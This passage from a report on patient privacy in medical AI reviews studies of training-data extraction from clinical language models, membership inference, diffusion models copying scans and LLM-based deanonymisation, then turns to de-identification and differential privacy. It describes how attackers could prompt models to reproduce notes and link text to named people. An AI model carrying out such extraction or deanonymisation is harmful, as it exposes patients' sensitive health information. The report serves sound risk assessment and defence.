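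The format of the prompt may explain part of the jump at the fourth stage. The first three prompts described the patient and then asked for a note. The fourth gave the appointment details in the layout of a real note, so the model only had to continue it. An attacker would need to know that layout, but anyone who downloads the weights can learn it by generating a few notes and looking at how they begin.

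Simple counts of matching text exaggerate the harm because some of that text is template, such as section headings and lines saying that the patient has no cough or chest pain. Ronaghi and colleagues found that template made up 36% of the copied text overall, and about 87.5% in the part of the note that lists symptoms organ by organ. They checked 100 of the passages that their software had marked as revealing and found that six were also template, so the true overall share may be nearer 40%.

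They also treat copied passages as less of a concern if they appear in several patients' notes, as 45% of them did. This is less convincing. "Major depressive disorder, single episode" may appear in thousands of records, but it still reveals something when a model writes it in a note about a named person.

Finally, the team tested the model before the training that turns a text generator into a chat assistant. That training might make the model less likely to continue a note, or more likely to answer direct requests for private information.

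### Text from published medical models

Li and colleagues tested models that other researchers had already released, including Me-LLaMA, which has 13 billion weights and was trained partly on notes from MIMIC-III. Given the first 50 tokens of a note, Me-LLaMA reproduced at least the next 30 tokens exactly in 15.3% of cases and at least the next 50 in 5.4%. A version of Llama 2 without this training reproduced at least 30 tokens in 0.1% of cases.

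The difference is far too large to be due to chance or to Me-LLaMA's greater size, and it supports the Clinical-T5 team's worry about models with a decoder. However, intensive-care notes contain a lot of standard wording, which Me-LLaMA could have learned from other patients' notes. Li and colleagues compared models with and without the training, but they didn't compare patients whose notes were in the training data with patients whose notes were not. Their result shows that Me-LLaMA can reproduce MIMIC text, but not how much of that text is specific to one patient.

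A tester also needs the beginning of the note. Someone without access to MIMIC could try typical openings, though Li and colleagues did not test how well that works. They describe their study as a measure of ordinary use and did not try to find the most a determined attacker could extract.

Their results also show that the way a model is trained strongly affects how much of its training text it repeats. The published version of PMC-LLaMA, another medical model, repeated at least 30 tokens from a set of exam questions in 18.2% of cases. When Li and colleagues trained the same model on the same questions themselves, the figure was 3.0%. They suspect that the original developers trained for too long.

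Training a model for a new task doesn't remove what it memorised earlier. Li and colleagues trained Meditron further on exam questions and then repeated the guideline test. Of the passages that at least one version reproduced, both reproduced 72% with 50-token prompts and 87% with 500-token prompts. A hospital's adapted version may therefore still reproduce text from the original developer's data.

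### Identifiers from hospital records

For their most realistic test, Li and colleagues trained a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights to suggest diagnoses, using 10,000 inpatient records from Yale that still included names and dates. After training, the model's first suggestion was right for 54.8% of new patients, up from 48.6%. Training also made the model much more likely to reproduce the records. The table shows how often the model's output included at least 30 consecutive tokens from the rest of a record.

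| Tokens of the record in the prompt | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| 200 | 0.7% | 17.3% |
| 300 | 4.2% | 23.8% |
| 500 | 7.2% | 28.2% |

The middle column shows that, given 500 tokens, the model matched 7.2% of the records before it had been trained on any of them. Hospital records are repetitive, so a model can sometimes predict a later passage from an earlier one without having memorised it. The increase after training is therefore better evidence of leakage than the 28.2% alone.

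Across 10,000 outputs, the trained model reproduced 3,192 identifiers that people confirmed in the original records. Of these, 2,212 were dates or ages, 901 were names and 79 were locations. At least some of the names probably belonged to doctors who had signed a report, since that is the example Li and colleagues give.

The researchers also read 200 outputs that overlapped substantially with the records. They found 30 identifiers that the de-identification software had missed, and took these as a sign that automatic de-identification isn't enough. But 23 of the 30 were mentions of the patient's sex, which HIPAA doesn't list as an identifier. The outputs contained 98 other pieces of sensitive information, including 19 mentions of alcohol or drug use and similar histories. These are stronger evidence, because de-identification software isn't designed to remove a history of drinking or an unusual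 treatment.

Stopping training when accuracy peaks avoids only the last part of the increase in memorisation. In a similar model, memorisation had risen substantially by the third or fourth pass through the records, but diagnoses kept improving until the seventh. The model reproduced text from 7.5% of the records at the seventh pass and 11.6% by the tenth.

### Structured health records

Structured records contain codes for diagnoses, drugs and test results, with no sentences to copy. A generative model of such records predicts the next codes from the first part of a patient's history. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* describes six tests for these models and applies them to EHRMamba2, which was trained on MIMIC-IV. One of the six, a membership test, found no clear signal.

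Another test compared the model's predictions with what had happened to 3,000 patients in the training data. It scored two histories as similar if they had related codes at about the same times, so two antibiotics counted as closer than an antibiotic and a painkiller. Predictions generally improved as the model got more of the patient's record. But the closest matches were short histories made up mostly of routine blood tests with normal results, which would reveal almost nothing about a patient.

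The researchers then looked for infectious diseases such as HIV, for substance abuse and for serious mental illness, after removing any directly related codes from the prompts.

| What the model received | Infectious disease (AUROC) | Substance abuse (AUROC) | Mental illness (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age only | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| First 10 codes | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| First 20 codes | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
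| First 50 codes | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

These scores would be worrying if they came from memorisation, but a good model should also predict illness better with more of a patient's history. In one case, the tested model predicted HIV after a blood test that showed very few of a certain type of immune cell, as a doctor might. In another, it predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of its attempts for a 48-year-old with a history of falls who had briefly visited the emergency department. The researchers considered this more suspicious because little in the prompt pointed to alcohol.

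The researchers changed the patient's age and ran the prompt again to test whether the model was recalling a patient or inferring from general patterns. If the prediction disappeared after a small change in age, the model had probably linked it to one person. In the two examples they describe in detail, hepatitis C and alcohol abuse, the model made similar predictions for people of similar ages, which suggests that it was following general patterns.

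This test worked well on an artificial model that the researchers had built to memorise a pattern. The model produced a rare code every time for the memorised pattern, but only about 2.5% of the time after they changed one digit. Results on real records are harder to interpret. Age affects the risk of many illnesses, so a prediction may change with age for good medical reasons. The test could also miss memorisation if the other codes in the prompt were enough to identify a patient, because the model could then make the same prediction at every age. A comparison with matched patients from outside the training data, as in Ronaghi and colleagues' study, would give a clearer answer.

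The researchers also tried to expose patients with rare diagnoses or procedures that appeared only once in the training data. They gave the model the patient's age and the rare code, and flagged two cases as concerning. The rare codes in those cases were for sedative dependence and a mild manic episode, which are themselves signs of substance abuse and mental illness, so the model could make the connection with little or no memorization of individual patients. The test found no leaks among patients over 85, who make up about 5% of MIMIC.

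There is no good evidence that EHRMamba2 reveals a patient's sensitive diagnoses to someone who knows only the patient's age. The risk from longer prompts is unclear. Someone who has the first 50 codes of a patient's record already knows a lot about that patient, but might still learn something new from the model.

### Copies of patient scans

Some researchers train image generators on private scans so that they can share artificial scans, or the generator itself, instead of the originals. This protects patients only if the artificial scans aren't copies of real ones. Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues found that they often are copies in *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data* (2024), which *Nature Biomedical Engineering* published in 2025.

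The models in this study were unconditional diffusion models, which generate scans without a prompt. In training, the software adds random noise to a compressed version of a scan, and the model learns to remove it. To make a new scan, the model starts with pure noise and removes it step by step. If the model has trained on only a few hundred scans, steering the noise towards one of them is an effective way to reduce its error.

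To find copies, Dar and colleagues trained a second network to turn each scan into a short list of numbers. They trained it to give nearly the same numbers for a scan and its flipped or rotated versions, and different numbers for different scans. They then used the correlation between two lists to measure how similar the scans were. Comparing pixels works poorly for this because a slightly rotated copy differs from the original almost everywhere.

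To decide what counted as a copy, the researchers paired each training scan with the most similar real scan kept out of training, and set a similarity threshold that only 5% of these pairs exceeded. An artificial scan counted as a copy if its similarity to a training scan exceeded that threshold. For each dataset, they generated as many artificial scans as there were training scans. The table gives the results for the software that produced the better images.

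| Type of scan | Training scans | Training scans copied | Artificial scans that were copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart CT (small regions around plaques) | 242 | 40.5% | 83.1% |
| Knee MRI | 904 | 48.2% | 87.4% |
| Brain MRI | 1,000 | 30.8% | 51.0% |
| Chest X-ray | 10,000 | 32.6% | 54.5% |

On average, 37.2% of training scans were copied, and 68.7% of artificial scans were identified as copies. These averages include results from a second program for the three sets of 3D scans.

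The method produces some false alarms, because different people can have similar scans. When Dar and colleagues ran it on real scans outside the generators' training data, it flagged 2.2% of the brain scans and 5.9% of the chest X-rays as copied. The rates in the table are far higher, so false alarms explain only a small part of them.

Most of the chest X-ray copies were also inexact. Two experts graded 50 of them, and each rejected six. Ignoring changes such as rotation or brightness, one expert judged six to be exact and the other judged 13 to be exact. The rest had small differences, such as missing blood vessels or wires. The heart scans were closer to the originals. One expert graded 16 of 25 as exact, and the other graded 22 as exact. An inexact copy could still show a patient's tumour or an unusual bone, but it could also lack the detail that makes the scan recognisable.

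Dar and colleagues trained generators on 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 chest X-rays, with the same number of passes through the data each time. As the training set grew, the share of patients whose scans the model copied fell from about 54% to 18%, but the number of copied X-rays rose from about 2,700 to 3,500. A hospital that reports only the percentage could therefore make a larger release look safer when it exposes more people. When the team instead kept the total number of training steps fixed, so that the model saw each of the 20,000 X-rays less often, the share fell to 5.7%, about the same as the rate of false alarms.

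Longer training increased copying in every dataset. The standard measures of image quality and variety did not reliably indicate it. Smaller models generally copied less, and so did models trained on randomly flipped and slightly rotated scans, although this sometimes made the images worse.

Other kinds of generator gave mixed results. One that builds images piece by piece, as a language model builds text, copied 40% to 58% of the 3D training scans. A generative adversarial network, which is trained against a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones, made reasonable chest X-rays, none of them true copies of training images, but radiologists preferred the X-rays from the diffusion model.

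Unlike with the language models, someone who downloads one of these generators doesn't need to know anything about a patient to obtain a copy of their scan. They can keep generating scans until copies appear. But they can't easily tell which scans are copies, because Dar and colleagues' method compares them with the training data. Repeats might help identify them. The 10,000 artificial chest X-rays included about 5,450 copies of 3,260 originals, so if a generator keeps producing nearly the same scan, it is probably copying a real patient's.

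The scans also have no names attached, so an attacker would need another scan of the same person or some distinctive feature to identify the patient. Dar and colleagues note that earlier researchers had trained networks to match chest X-rays from the same patient, so identification is a realistic concern when an attacker has access to a second set of labelled scans.

The datasets in this study were small, and the rates may be much lower for a generator trained on hundreds of thousands of scans. In *Can Diffusion Models Generalize?*, Dombrowski and Kainz (2026) examine the difficulty of keeping patients anonymous without excluding groups already underrepresented in the data.

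### What this means for classifiers

None of these experiments recovered a record from a classifier. A chest X-ray classifier returns a short list of probabilities and cannot be prompted to generate an X-ray. The copying rates for diffusion models therefore don't measure how often someone could recover a scan from a classifier trained on the same data. The demonstrated risk for medical image classifiers is membership inference, which doesn't reveal what a scan looked like.

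This doesn't prove that recovery from a classifier is impossible. In principle, someone could adapt the weight-based membership attack to search for unknown images whose gradients would account for the final weights. This would be much harder than a membership test, because the attacker would have to work out every pixel of every image instead of one number for each known image. A network trained on hundreds of thousands of X-rays has far fewer weights than its training images have pixels, so the whole collection can't be reconstructed exactly, but recovery of a few unusual images is harder to rule out.

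Some classifiers are built on a generative model. A developer could, for example, give Me-LLaMA an output layer for labelling notes. Anyone who downloads the full weights can replace that layer with the original one from the public version of the model and try to generate text again. Li and colleagues didn't test a model converted in this way, but their results on Meditron suggest that much of the memorised text could survive the extra training. Developers should therefore test such classifiers for extraction as well as membership inference before publishing the weights.

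## How likely is a released model to harm a patient?

A leak from a model harms a patient only if several other conditions are met. Suppose a newspaper wants to know whether a politician has had cancer, and a company has published a model trained on the blood tests of cancer patients. The newspaper has a motive, and *De-identification is not enough* (2024) gives press interest in a public figure as one example. It also needs prior information, in this case one of the politician's blood tests. The model then has to reveal something that the blood test doesn't, and the newspaper has to confirm that the result isn't due to chance. It must also link the result to the politician, which is easy if it started with a named blood test but hard for someone who has extracted a note with no name on it. Finally, the fact has to be one that could harm the politician if revealed, which a history of cancer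 might but a routine eye test wouldn't.

The chance of harm is the product of the chances of getting past each of these hurdles. If each of five hurdles stopped four attempts in five, about one attempt in 3,000 would end in harm. The real chances are unknown and vary widely between models and patients.

When a model is openly released, the main obstacle to a membership test is getting the patient's record. Georg Kaissis suggests in a Technical University of Munich press release, *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026), that an attacker might use data from a cyberattack.

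Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT doubts that many people who could get past that obstacle would attack a model. In Ouyang's *MIT scientists, including an IMES faculty member, investigate memorization risk*, she says an attack that requires the dates and values of a dozen laboratory tests poses very little risk, because someone with that much protected data has little reason to attack a model for more. This is a good objection to attacks that need most of a record, but it is weaker against the attack that Ronaghi and colleagues tested, which needed only appointment details.

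### What the attacker knows and what the model adds

*Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues, 2026) classifies leaks along two axes. The first is what someone must already know about a patient to cause or verify the leak, ranging from nothing to information that others could link to the patient, such as a medication list. The second is what the model reveals, ranging from linkable information to details that identify the patient directly, such as a name.

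They illustrate the axes with invented scenarios. In one, a user asks an image generator for a typical brain scan and gets a near-copy of a real patient's, which is low on both axes. In another, a doctor types "Follow up with cardiology, Dr." and the hospital's software completes the sentence with a different patient's name and a telephone number. That leak involves no attacker or motive, and it identifies the patient immediately.

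A third scenario involves a public model for reading microscope slides, trained on a group of breast cancer patients. A researcher has part of a slide from a known patient. The model responds to it much as it does to slides from its training data, and differently from how it responds to similar slides outside that data, so the researcher concludes that the patient was probably in the breast cancer group. How much this reveals depends on the slide and the training data, as these variations show.

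| Slide the researcher has | Patients in the training data | What a correct match adds |
|---|---|---|
| Breast tumour | Breast cancer patients | Almost nothing, because the slide already shows cancer |
| Healthy breast tissue | Breast cancer patients | The patient has or had breast cancer |
| Healthy breast tissue | Everyone who had a biopsy at one hospital | Where the patient had the biopsy |

The two axes sort information by how easily it identifies someone, not by how sensitive it is, so all three variations fall in the same place. Tonekaboni and colleagues say separately that the severity of a leak depends on what the model adds to the attacker's existing knowledge, which is the more useful test for a developer.

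It can also be hard to place a leak on the axes. In another scenario, a user asks for an example note about a woman in her thirties, seen at a named hospital in a given month with particular findings. Tonekaboni and colleagues classify this as requiring no information about a specific patient. But the patient in the scenario had posted similar details online, and they define linkable personal information in a way that may include social media posts. If the user took the details from her posts, the user was targeting her with personal information.

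### Genetic markers from a drug dose

Researchers disagree about whether some inferences count as leaks. The best-known example concerns warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients, partly because of two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9. In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) fitted a dosing formula to data from 2,644 patients, then used it in reverse to infer those patients' genes.

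They assumed that the attacker had the formula and knew its typical error, the patient's settled dose, and basic facts such as age, race, height and weight. The attacker also knew how common each characteristic was among the patients. For each possible version $g$ of a gene, the attack calculates a score:

$$\text{score}(g) = \sum_{x:\,x_{\text{gene}}=g} P(y \mid f(x)) \prod_i p_i(x_i)$$

Here $x$ runs through every full description of a patient that fits the known facts and includes version $g$. The formula predicts a dose $f(x)$ for each description, and $P(y \mid f(x))$ is the probability of the patient's real dose $y$ given that prediction. The last term gives more weight to common characteristics. The attacker chooses the version with the highest score.

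The attack correctly predicted the patient's version of the VKORC1 gene for up to 58% of patients, compared with 36% for always guessing the most common version. A model built specifically to predict the gene was only about 5 percentage points more accurate than the attack. For CYP2C9, the attack was no more accurate than guessing.

Critics such as Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, reply that learning a fact about a population is not a leak of a participant's data. For example, an insurer can learn something about every smoker from a study showing that smoking causes lung cancer, including smokers who took no part in it, but the study has not leaked their medical records. OpenDP's *cs208 annotated bibliography*, a reading list on data privacy, includes a 2016 blog post by McSherry responding to inference attacks on machine learning.

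Fredrikson and colleagues' results can be used to test this objection, because they also ran the attack on 853 patients whose data they had not used to fit the formula. For VKORC1, the attack was 3 percentage points less accurate on these patients. So roughly 19 of the 22 points gained over guessing came from the general relationship between genes and dose, and patients could not have avoided that by staying out of the study. The other 3 points came from information leaked about participants. The gap is small, but it remained on average when the team divided the patients in 100 different ways.

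The 22 points may also overstate what the formula added. The 36% baseline did not use anything the attacker knew about the patient, including race and dose. Someone who knew from published research how VKORC1 affects dosing might have beaten that baseline without the formula.

McSherry's objection therefore applies to most of the warfarin result, but the inference can still do harm, because an employer who learns about a worker's genes can misuse the information whether or not the worker was in the study. A patient deciding whether to take part should care mainly about the 3 points, while a developer deciding whether to publish should consider all 22. Withholding a formula protects almost nobody if similar ones are already public, as they are for warfarin.

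A released model can also harm groups of patients by revealing facts about them. *Safeguarding biomedical AI*, a 2026 review, warns that attackers may be able to infer how common a disease was in a model's training data, or the demographic make-up of the patients, and that this could violate the privacy of whole communities. Removing one patient's record from the data would do little to prevent these inferences.

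### How often a match is right

Even an attack that works better than chance can produce mostly wrong answers. Suppose someone tests 10,000 people, 100 of whom are in a model's training data. The attack detects 10% of those 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,900. That makes 10 correct matches and 99 false ones, so only about 9% of the matches are right:

$$\frac{10}{10 + 99} \approx 0.09$$

A match still raises the chance that a person is in the training data from 1% to 9%. It multiplies the odds by the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate, which is 10 here. The result depends heavily on the odds before the test.

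Now suppose a hospital gave the same blood test to 200 people and trained a model on the 100 who turned out to have a rare cancer. The same attack would produce 10 correct matches and one false one, so 91% of matches would correctly reveal a cancer diagnosis. But the tester has to know that the person was one of the 200, and anyone who knows that already has grounds to suspect cancer. A negative result would lower the chance that the person had the cancer only from 50% to 48%, because the attack misses 90% of the people in the training data.

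Knolle and colleagues found that the detection rate also varies between patients. The table compares these cases with a typical patient (AUROC 0.51) and a highly exposed one (AUROC 0.99). The last three rows are based on the assumption that scores follow bell curves of equal width.

| Case | Chance before the test | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Chance after a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 members among 10,000 people | 1% | 10% | 1% | 9% |
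| 100 members among 200 people | 50% | 10% | 1% | 91% |
| Typical patient | 1% | 1.1% | 1% | 1.1% |
| Highly exposed patient | 1% | 83% | 1% | 46% |
| Highly exposed patient, stricter threshold | 1% | 58% | 0.1% | 85% |

A match can be close to proof for a highly exposed patient if the tester can set the threshold accurately, but it is almost no evidence for a typical patient. The tester can also use reference models to tell whether a patient is highly exposed.

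In the TUM press release, Moritz Knolle imagines a former cancer patient who applies for private insurance years after treatment. An attacker has discovered that the patient's data was used to train a tumour model, the information reaches the insurer, and the patient pays more without finding out why. False matches can do harm too, because an insurer relying on the first attack in the table would also charge more to 99 people who were not in the training data. The insurer may accept these errors as long as people with matches cost more on average.

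Tonekaboni and colleagues point out that language models can produce text that closely matches a real document they were never trained on. An outsider who extracts a note from a model and can't check it against the training data may believe an invented diagnosis.

### Linking text to a person

De-identification is supposed to stop anyone from tying an extracted note to a patient, but it has always had weaknesses. Latanya Sweeney, for example, used public records to find the Massachusetts governor's medical records in a dataset without names. Such linking used to require tables of data that a computer could match, or hours of work by a skilled investigator. Language models can now do much of this linking from ordinary text.

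Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether a language model with web search could identify 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, from descriptions based on their posts, with names and links removed. The model correctly identified 226 (67%) and named the wrong person for 25, at $1 to $4 per profile. It also appears to have identified 9 of 33 scientists from interview transcripts that the AI company Anthropic had published without names.

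The forum users were easier targets than most people because the team had chosen users who linked to their own LinkedIn pages. The amount of text also mattered when the team matched film fans' posts across different Reddit communities in a separate test. At a threshold where 90% of matches were right, the team found 3.1% of users who had mentioned only one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned at least ten. A model that reveals several notes about the same patient may therefore do more damage than one that reveals a single sentence.

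Lermen and colleagues also considered what happens when few of the people an attacker searches for are in the set of possible matches. The share of matches that are right is then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + \pi w + (1-\pi) f}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of profiles that have a true match. Of those profiles, the attack links a share $r$ to the right person and a share $w$ to the wrong one. It also links a share $f$ of the profiles without a true match to somebody.

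The team reports that when only one profile in 10,000 had a match, the attack could still find about 9% of true matches, with 90% of its answers right. The test was too small to establish that 90%. Reaching it at that base rate requires a false-match rate $f$ of no more than about one in a million, and the team tested only 5,000 profiles without a match. A single false match among them would have cut the precision to about 4%. The team must therefore have seen none, but that is compatible with a value of $f$ as high as 0.06%, at which fewer than 2% of the answers would be right.

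Masking names offers limited protection against these methods. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, created 822 artificial interviews based on real people with public web pages. The five best combinations of model and settings identified the people behind 47% to 48% of the interviews. They then masked the names of people, places and organisations in a sample of the interviews that models had identified, and at least one model still identified 85.3% of the sample. Two of the five best models have public weights, so an attacker could run them without a company monitoring the requests.

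These interviews described people's work, which their web pages also described, but patients' notes contain diagnoses and blood results, which for most people aren't online. Lermen and colleagues cite a study in which even the best language models struggled to identify people in anonymised court decisions. Patients are probably most at risk when public information about them overlaps with their notes, as with politicians, people injured in a reported accident and people who post about a rare illness.

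Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, tested whether real medical notes could be linked back to patients after de-identification. They used standard software to remove identifiers from 222,949 notes from 170,283 patients at a New York hospital. They then trained a small language model to guess six facts from each note: the patient's sex, borough, type of insurance and whether they lived in a richer or poorer area, and the month and year of the note. Finally, they picked a patient at random from those in the hospital's database who matched the guesses.

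At the best settings, the attack found the right patient 0.34% of the time, about 37 times as often as guessing the most common value for each fact did. Jiang and colleagues calculate that the same rate would expose roughly 170 patients in a collection the size of MIMIC-IV. But an attacker who named one person for every note would be wrong more than 99% of the time and could not tell which names were right. The test also gave the attacker a database of every possible patient, which few outsiders have.

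In other respects, the attack tested was weak. The language model was small and old, it had no web search, and the attack made no use of unusual details such as a rare hobby. A modern model given the whole note and internet access might be much better at identifying a few distinctive patients. Jiang and colleagues' average doesn't show how many such patients there are.

### Documented harm and ordinary breaches

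A brief search of the web and the medical literature found no documented case of a patient harmed by a leak from a released clinical model. OECD's *Medical AI Models Expose Privacy Risks for Vulnerable Patients* (2026), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents, covers Knolle and colleagues' study, in which researchers attacked models to measure the risk. The entry describes the harm as "realized, not just potential", but it names no injured patient, and the explanation for its classification is AI-generated.

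Seastedt, Schwab and colleagues (2022), in *Global healthcare fairness*, did a larger search for cases in which someone had identified a patient from publicly available health datasets. According to BIDMC's *Risks of Sharing De-Identified Health Care Data for Research Purposes Are Low* (2022), they found none in PubMed, a database of medical papers, or in more than 10,000 US media publications between September 2016 and September 2021. Over the same five years, thieves took the health records of nearly 100 million people from systems that were supposed to be secure.

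Seastedt worked at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, the hospital whose records make up MIMIC, and the paper argues for more data sharing. The findings are still useful, but they don't cover models. The search also ended before language models made linking much easier. News reports are also a poor way to detect this kind of harm. Someone who downloads a model and tests a record on their own computer leaves no trace, and a patient who is refused insurance as a result has no reason to suspect the model.

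Ordinary data breaches are common. Ouyang reports that the US health department recorded 747 breaches in 24 months that each affected more than 500 people, about one a day. Most involved hacking or other IT incidents. A stolen hospital record may come with a name, a diagnosis and an address, so the thief doesn't need to confirm or link anything. Tonekaboni and colleagues, who take leakage from models seriously, acknowledge that breaches are often a simpler way to get sensitive information.

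For most patients, a breach at their hospital is therefore probably a much greater danger than a classifier trained on their de-identified records. This comparison applies less to models trained on notes that still contain names, or to patients whose records stand out because they have a rare disease. It is also a weak argument for releasing a risky model, since the model's risk comes on top of the risk from breaches.

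Breaches can also make attacks on models easier. Besides the records that Kaissis mentions, thieves might take an appointment list with names, dates of birth, doctors and visit dates but no diagnoses. The list alone would reveal little about why anyone had seen a doctor, but combined with a model like the one Ronaghi and colleagues tested, it could reveal some patients' HIV status or abortions.

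## Which technical protections work, and what do they cost?

Ronaghi and colleagues could prompt a model for one patient's diagnoses because the notes it was trained on still contained names and dates. The easiest protection is to remove such details before training, but this does little to hide whose records were used. Differential privacy limits how much the model can reveal about whose records were used, and the developer can calculate that limit, but it usually reduces accuracy somewhat. Most other measures either offer no guarantee or stop working once someone has downloaded the weights.

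### De-identification and synthetic notes

*De-identification is not enough* describes a classifier trained on 8,066 de-identified discharge summaries from MIMIC-III. The classifier gave each note a probability for each of the 50 most common billing codes. A second program learned to tell training notes from other notes using only those probabilities. Its AUROC was 0.79, and it flagged training notes 47 percentage points more often than other notes.

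Few outsiders could match this result, because the second program learned from notes already marked as in or out of the training data, and normally only a model's owner has those labels. The result shows that a model can reveal who was in its training data even when the data contains no names. It doesn't show how much de-identification helped, because the team didn't test a classifier trained on notes with names in them.

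The team then tried replacing the real notes with synthetic ones. Software extracted key phrases from each real note, and GPT-3.5 wrote a new patient description using those phrases in the same order. The team trained the classifier on the synthetic notes and tested whether it revealed which real notes they came from. The table compares classifiers trained on 4,033 real notes with classifiers trained on synthetic versions of them. The ranges cover two versions of GPT-3.5.

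| Training notes | F1 for assigning codes | Attack's AUROC | Extra flagging of training notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, de-identified | 0.69 | 0.75 | 37 points |
| Synthetic, from 1,000 key phrases | 0.67–0.68 | 0.73–0.74 | 35 points |
| Synthetic, from 500 | 0.67 | 0.71–0.73 | 34 points |
| Synthetic, from 250 | 0.66 | 0.71–0.72 | 32–34 points |

The synthetic notes were almost as useful as the real ones and leaked almost as much. This isn't surprising, because each was a rewrite of one patient's note. Synthetic notes not based on a particular patient's note might leak less, but the team didn't test any.

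Researchers in the Netherlands and Sweden have concentrated on removing or replacing names. Verkijk and Vossen (2022) removed names from the training notes of a Dutch model, MedRoBERTa.nl, and then from its vocabulary. Where a name belonged in a sentence, the model suggested something like a name 0.2% of the time, and never the original one. Vakili and Dalianis (2023) compared models trained on English sentences from a version of MIMIC-III that contained names with models trained after those names were replaced. Membership inference worked about equally well on both, and they concluded that such attacks can't measure the benefit of replacing names. *De-identification is not enough* concludes that replacing names doesn't prevent membership inference. Both conclusions are right, because replacing names makes leaked text harder to link to a patient, which a membership test doesn't measure.

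In a follow-up study, Vakili, Henriksson and Dalianis (2024) replaced identifying details in all the training data of Swedish clinical models and found almost no loss of performance on five tasks. Developers therefore have little reason to train on notes that contain real names.

Removing the name from an image file is less effective, because the image itself can identify the patient. *Deep learning-based patient re-identification is able to exploit the biometric nature* (2022) shows that someone who has one chest X-ray of a known person can use a neural network to find that person's other X-rays in a public dataset, along with any information attached to them.

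### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much the finished model can depend on any one record. Let $M$ be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ by one record. The procedure is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $O$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in O] + \delta.$$

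Smaller values of ε give more privacy. If δ is zero and ε is 0.1, no outcome can be more than about 1.1 times as likely with the record as without it. If ε is 1 instead, the limit is about 2.7 times.

This also limits how much a match in a membership test can reveal. With δ at zero, no result can multiply the odds that a record was in the training data by more than $e^{\varepsilon}$. The guarantee weakens quickly as ε grows. If the chance was 1% before the test, it can be at most 2.7% afterwards at ε = 1, 60% at ε = 5, and 97% at ε = 8. These are worst cases, and real attacks usually reveal much less.

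The δ term allows a small chance that the limit fails. *Differential Privacy for Deep Learning in Medicine* (Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues, 2025), a review of 74 studies, recommends a δ of no more than $1/n$ for a dataset of $n$ records. But δ should be far smaller than $1/n$, because a procedure that published one randomly chosen record in full would satisfy differential privacy with δ = $1/n$.

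The guarantee of differential privacy holds whatever people later do with the model, even if they inspect every weight, combine the model with stolen records or invent a new attack. Gaboardi, in *Differential Privacy*, calls this property resilience to post-processing. It makes differential privacy especially suitable for open releases. Synthetic notes from a generator trained this way therefore have the same protection.

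However, the privacy loss adds up across releases, so two models trained on the same records, each with ε = 1, together guarantee only ε = 2. Differential privacy also isn't designed to stop people from learning facts about a population, so it would still allow most of the warfarin inference. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, share McSherry's view that such facts aren't leaks.

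### Clipping and noise

The usual way to train a neural network with this guarantee is a modified form of stochastic gradient descent called DP-SGD. At each step, the software picks a random batch of $B$ records. It calculates the gradient $g_i$ for each record $i$, then does two things that ordinary training doesn't:

$$\tilde g_i = g_i \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right), \qquad \hat g = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_i \tilde g_i + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right).$$

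The first formula clips each gradient longer than $C$ by shortening it to length $C$ without changing its direction. In a model with two weights and $C = 1$, a gradient of (3, 4) has length 5, so it becomes (0.6, 0.8). A gradient of (0.3, 0.4) has length 0.5, so it stays the same. The second formula adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise for every weight and divides by the batch size. The software then adjusts the weights using $\hat g$ and starts again with a new batch.

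Suppose the batch has 100 records and σ is 1. One record can move the average gradient by at most 0.01, and the noise on each weight is typically also about 0.01, so nobody can reliably tell whether that record was in the batch. But if the gradients of 60 records point in the same direction, they can move the average by up to 0.6, far more than the noise. The model therefore learns what many patients have in common and little of what is specific to one patient. It also has trouble learning about conditions that only a few patients have.

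Each training step reveals a little more about the records, so the software keeps a running total of ε, and the developer stops training before the total exceeds the chosen limit.

### Several records from one patient

The definition concerns one record, but a patient may have many. Suppose someone contributed five X-rays to a model trained with ε = 1 and δ = 0. Let $D_0$ be the full dataset and $D_k$ the same dataset without $k$ of those X-rays. Each removal can change a probability by a factor of at most $e$, so

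$$\Pr[M(D_0) \in O] \le e\,\Pr[M(D_1) \in O] \le \dots \le e^{5}\,\Pr[M(D_5) \in O].$$

The patient's guarantee is therefore only ε = 5. In the earlier example of a 1% chance before the test, the ceiling afterwards rises from 2.7% to 60%. A nonzero δ also grows, by a factor of up to 86 in this case. These are upper limits, and the patient's real exposure may be much lower, but some patients in Knolle and colleagues' privately trained models were more exposed than the limit for one record allows.

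A developer can apply differential privacy to patients instead of individual records. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) describes a version of DP-SGD that picks people at random, averages the gradients from several of each person's records and clips that average. Someone with 40 X-rays then has no more influence than someone with one. The developer needs to know which records belong to the same patient, and some datasets don't include that information.

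Researchers still often use the weaker guarantee, which protects each training example separately rather than all of a patient's data together. *PrivMedChat* (2026) applies it to a model trained on conversations between doctors and patients. The paper acknowledges that health care may need patient-level protection but leaves that to future work.

### What differential privacy costs in accuracy

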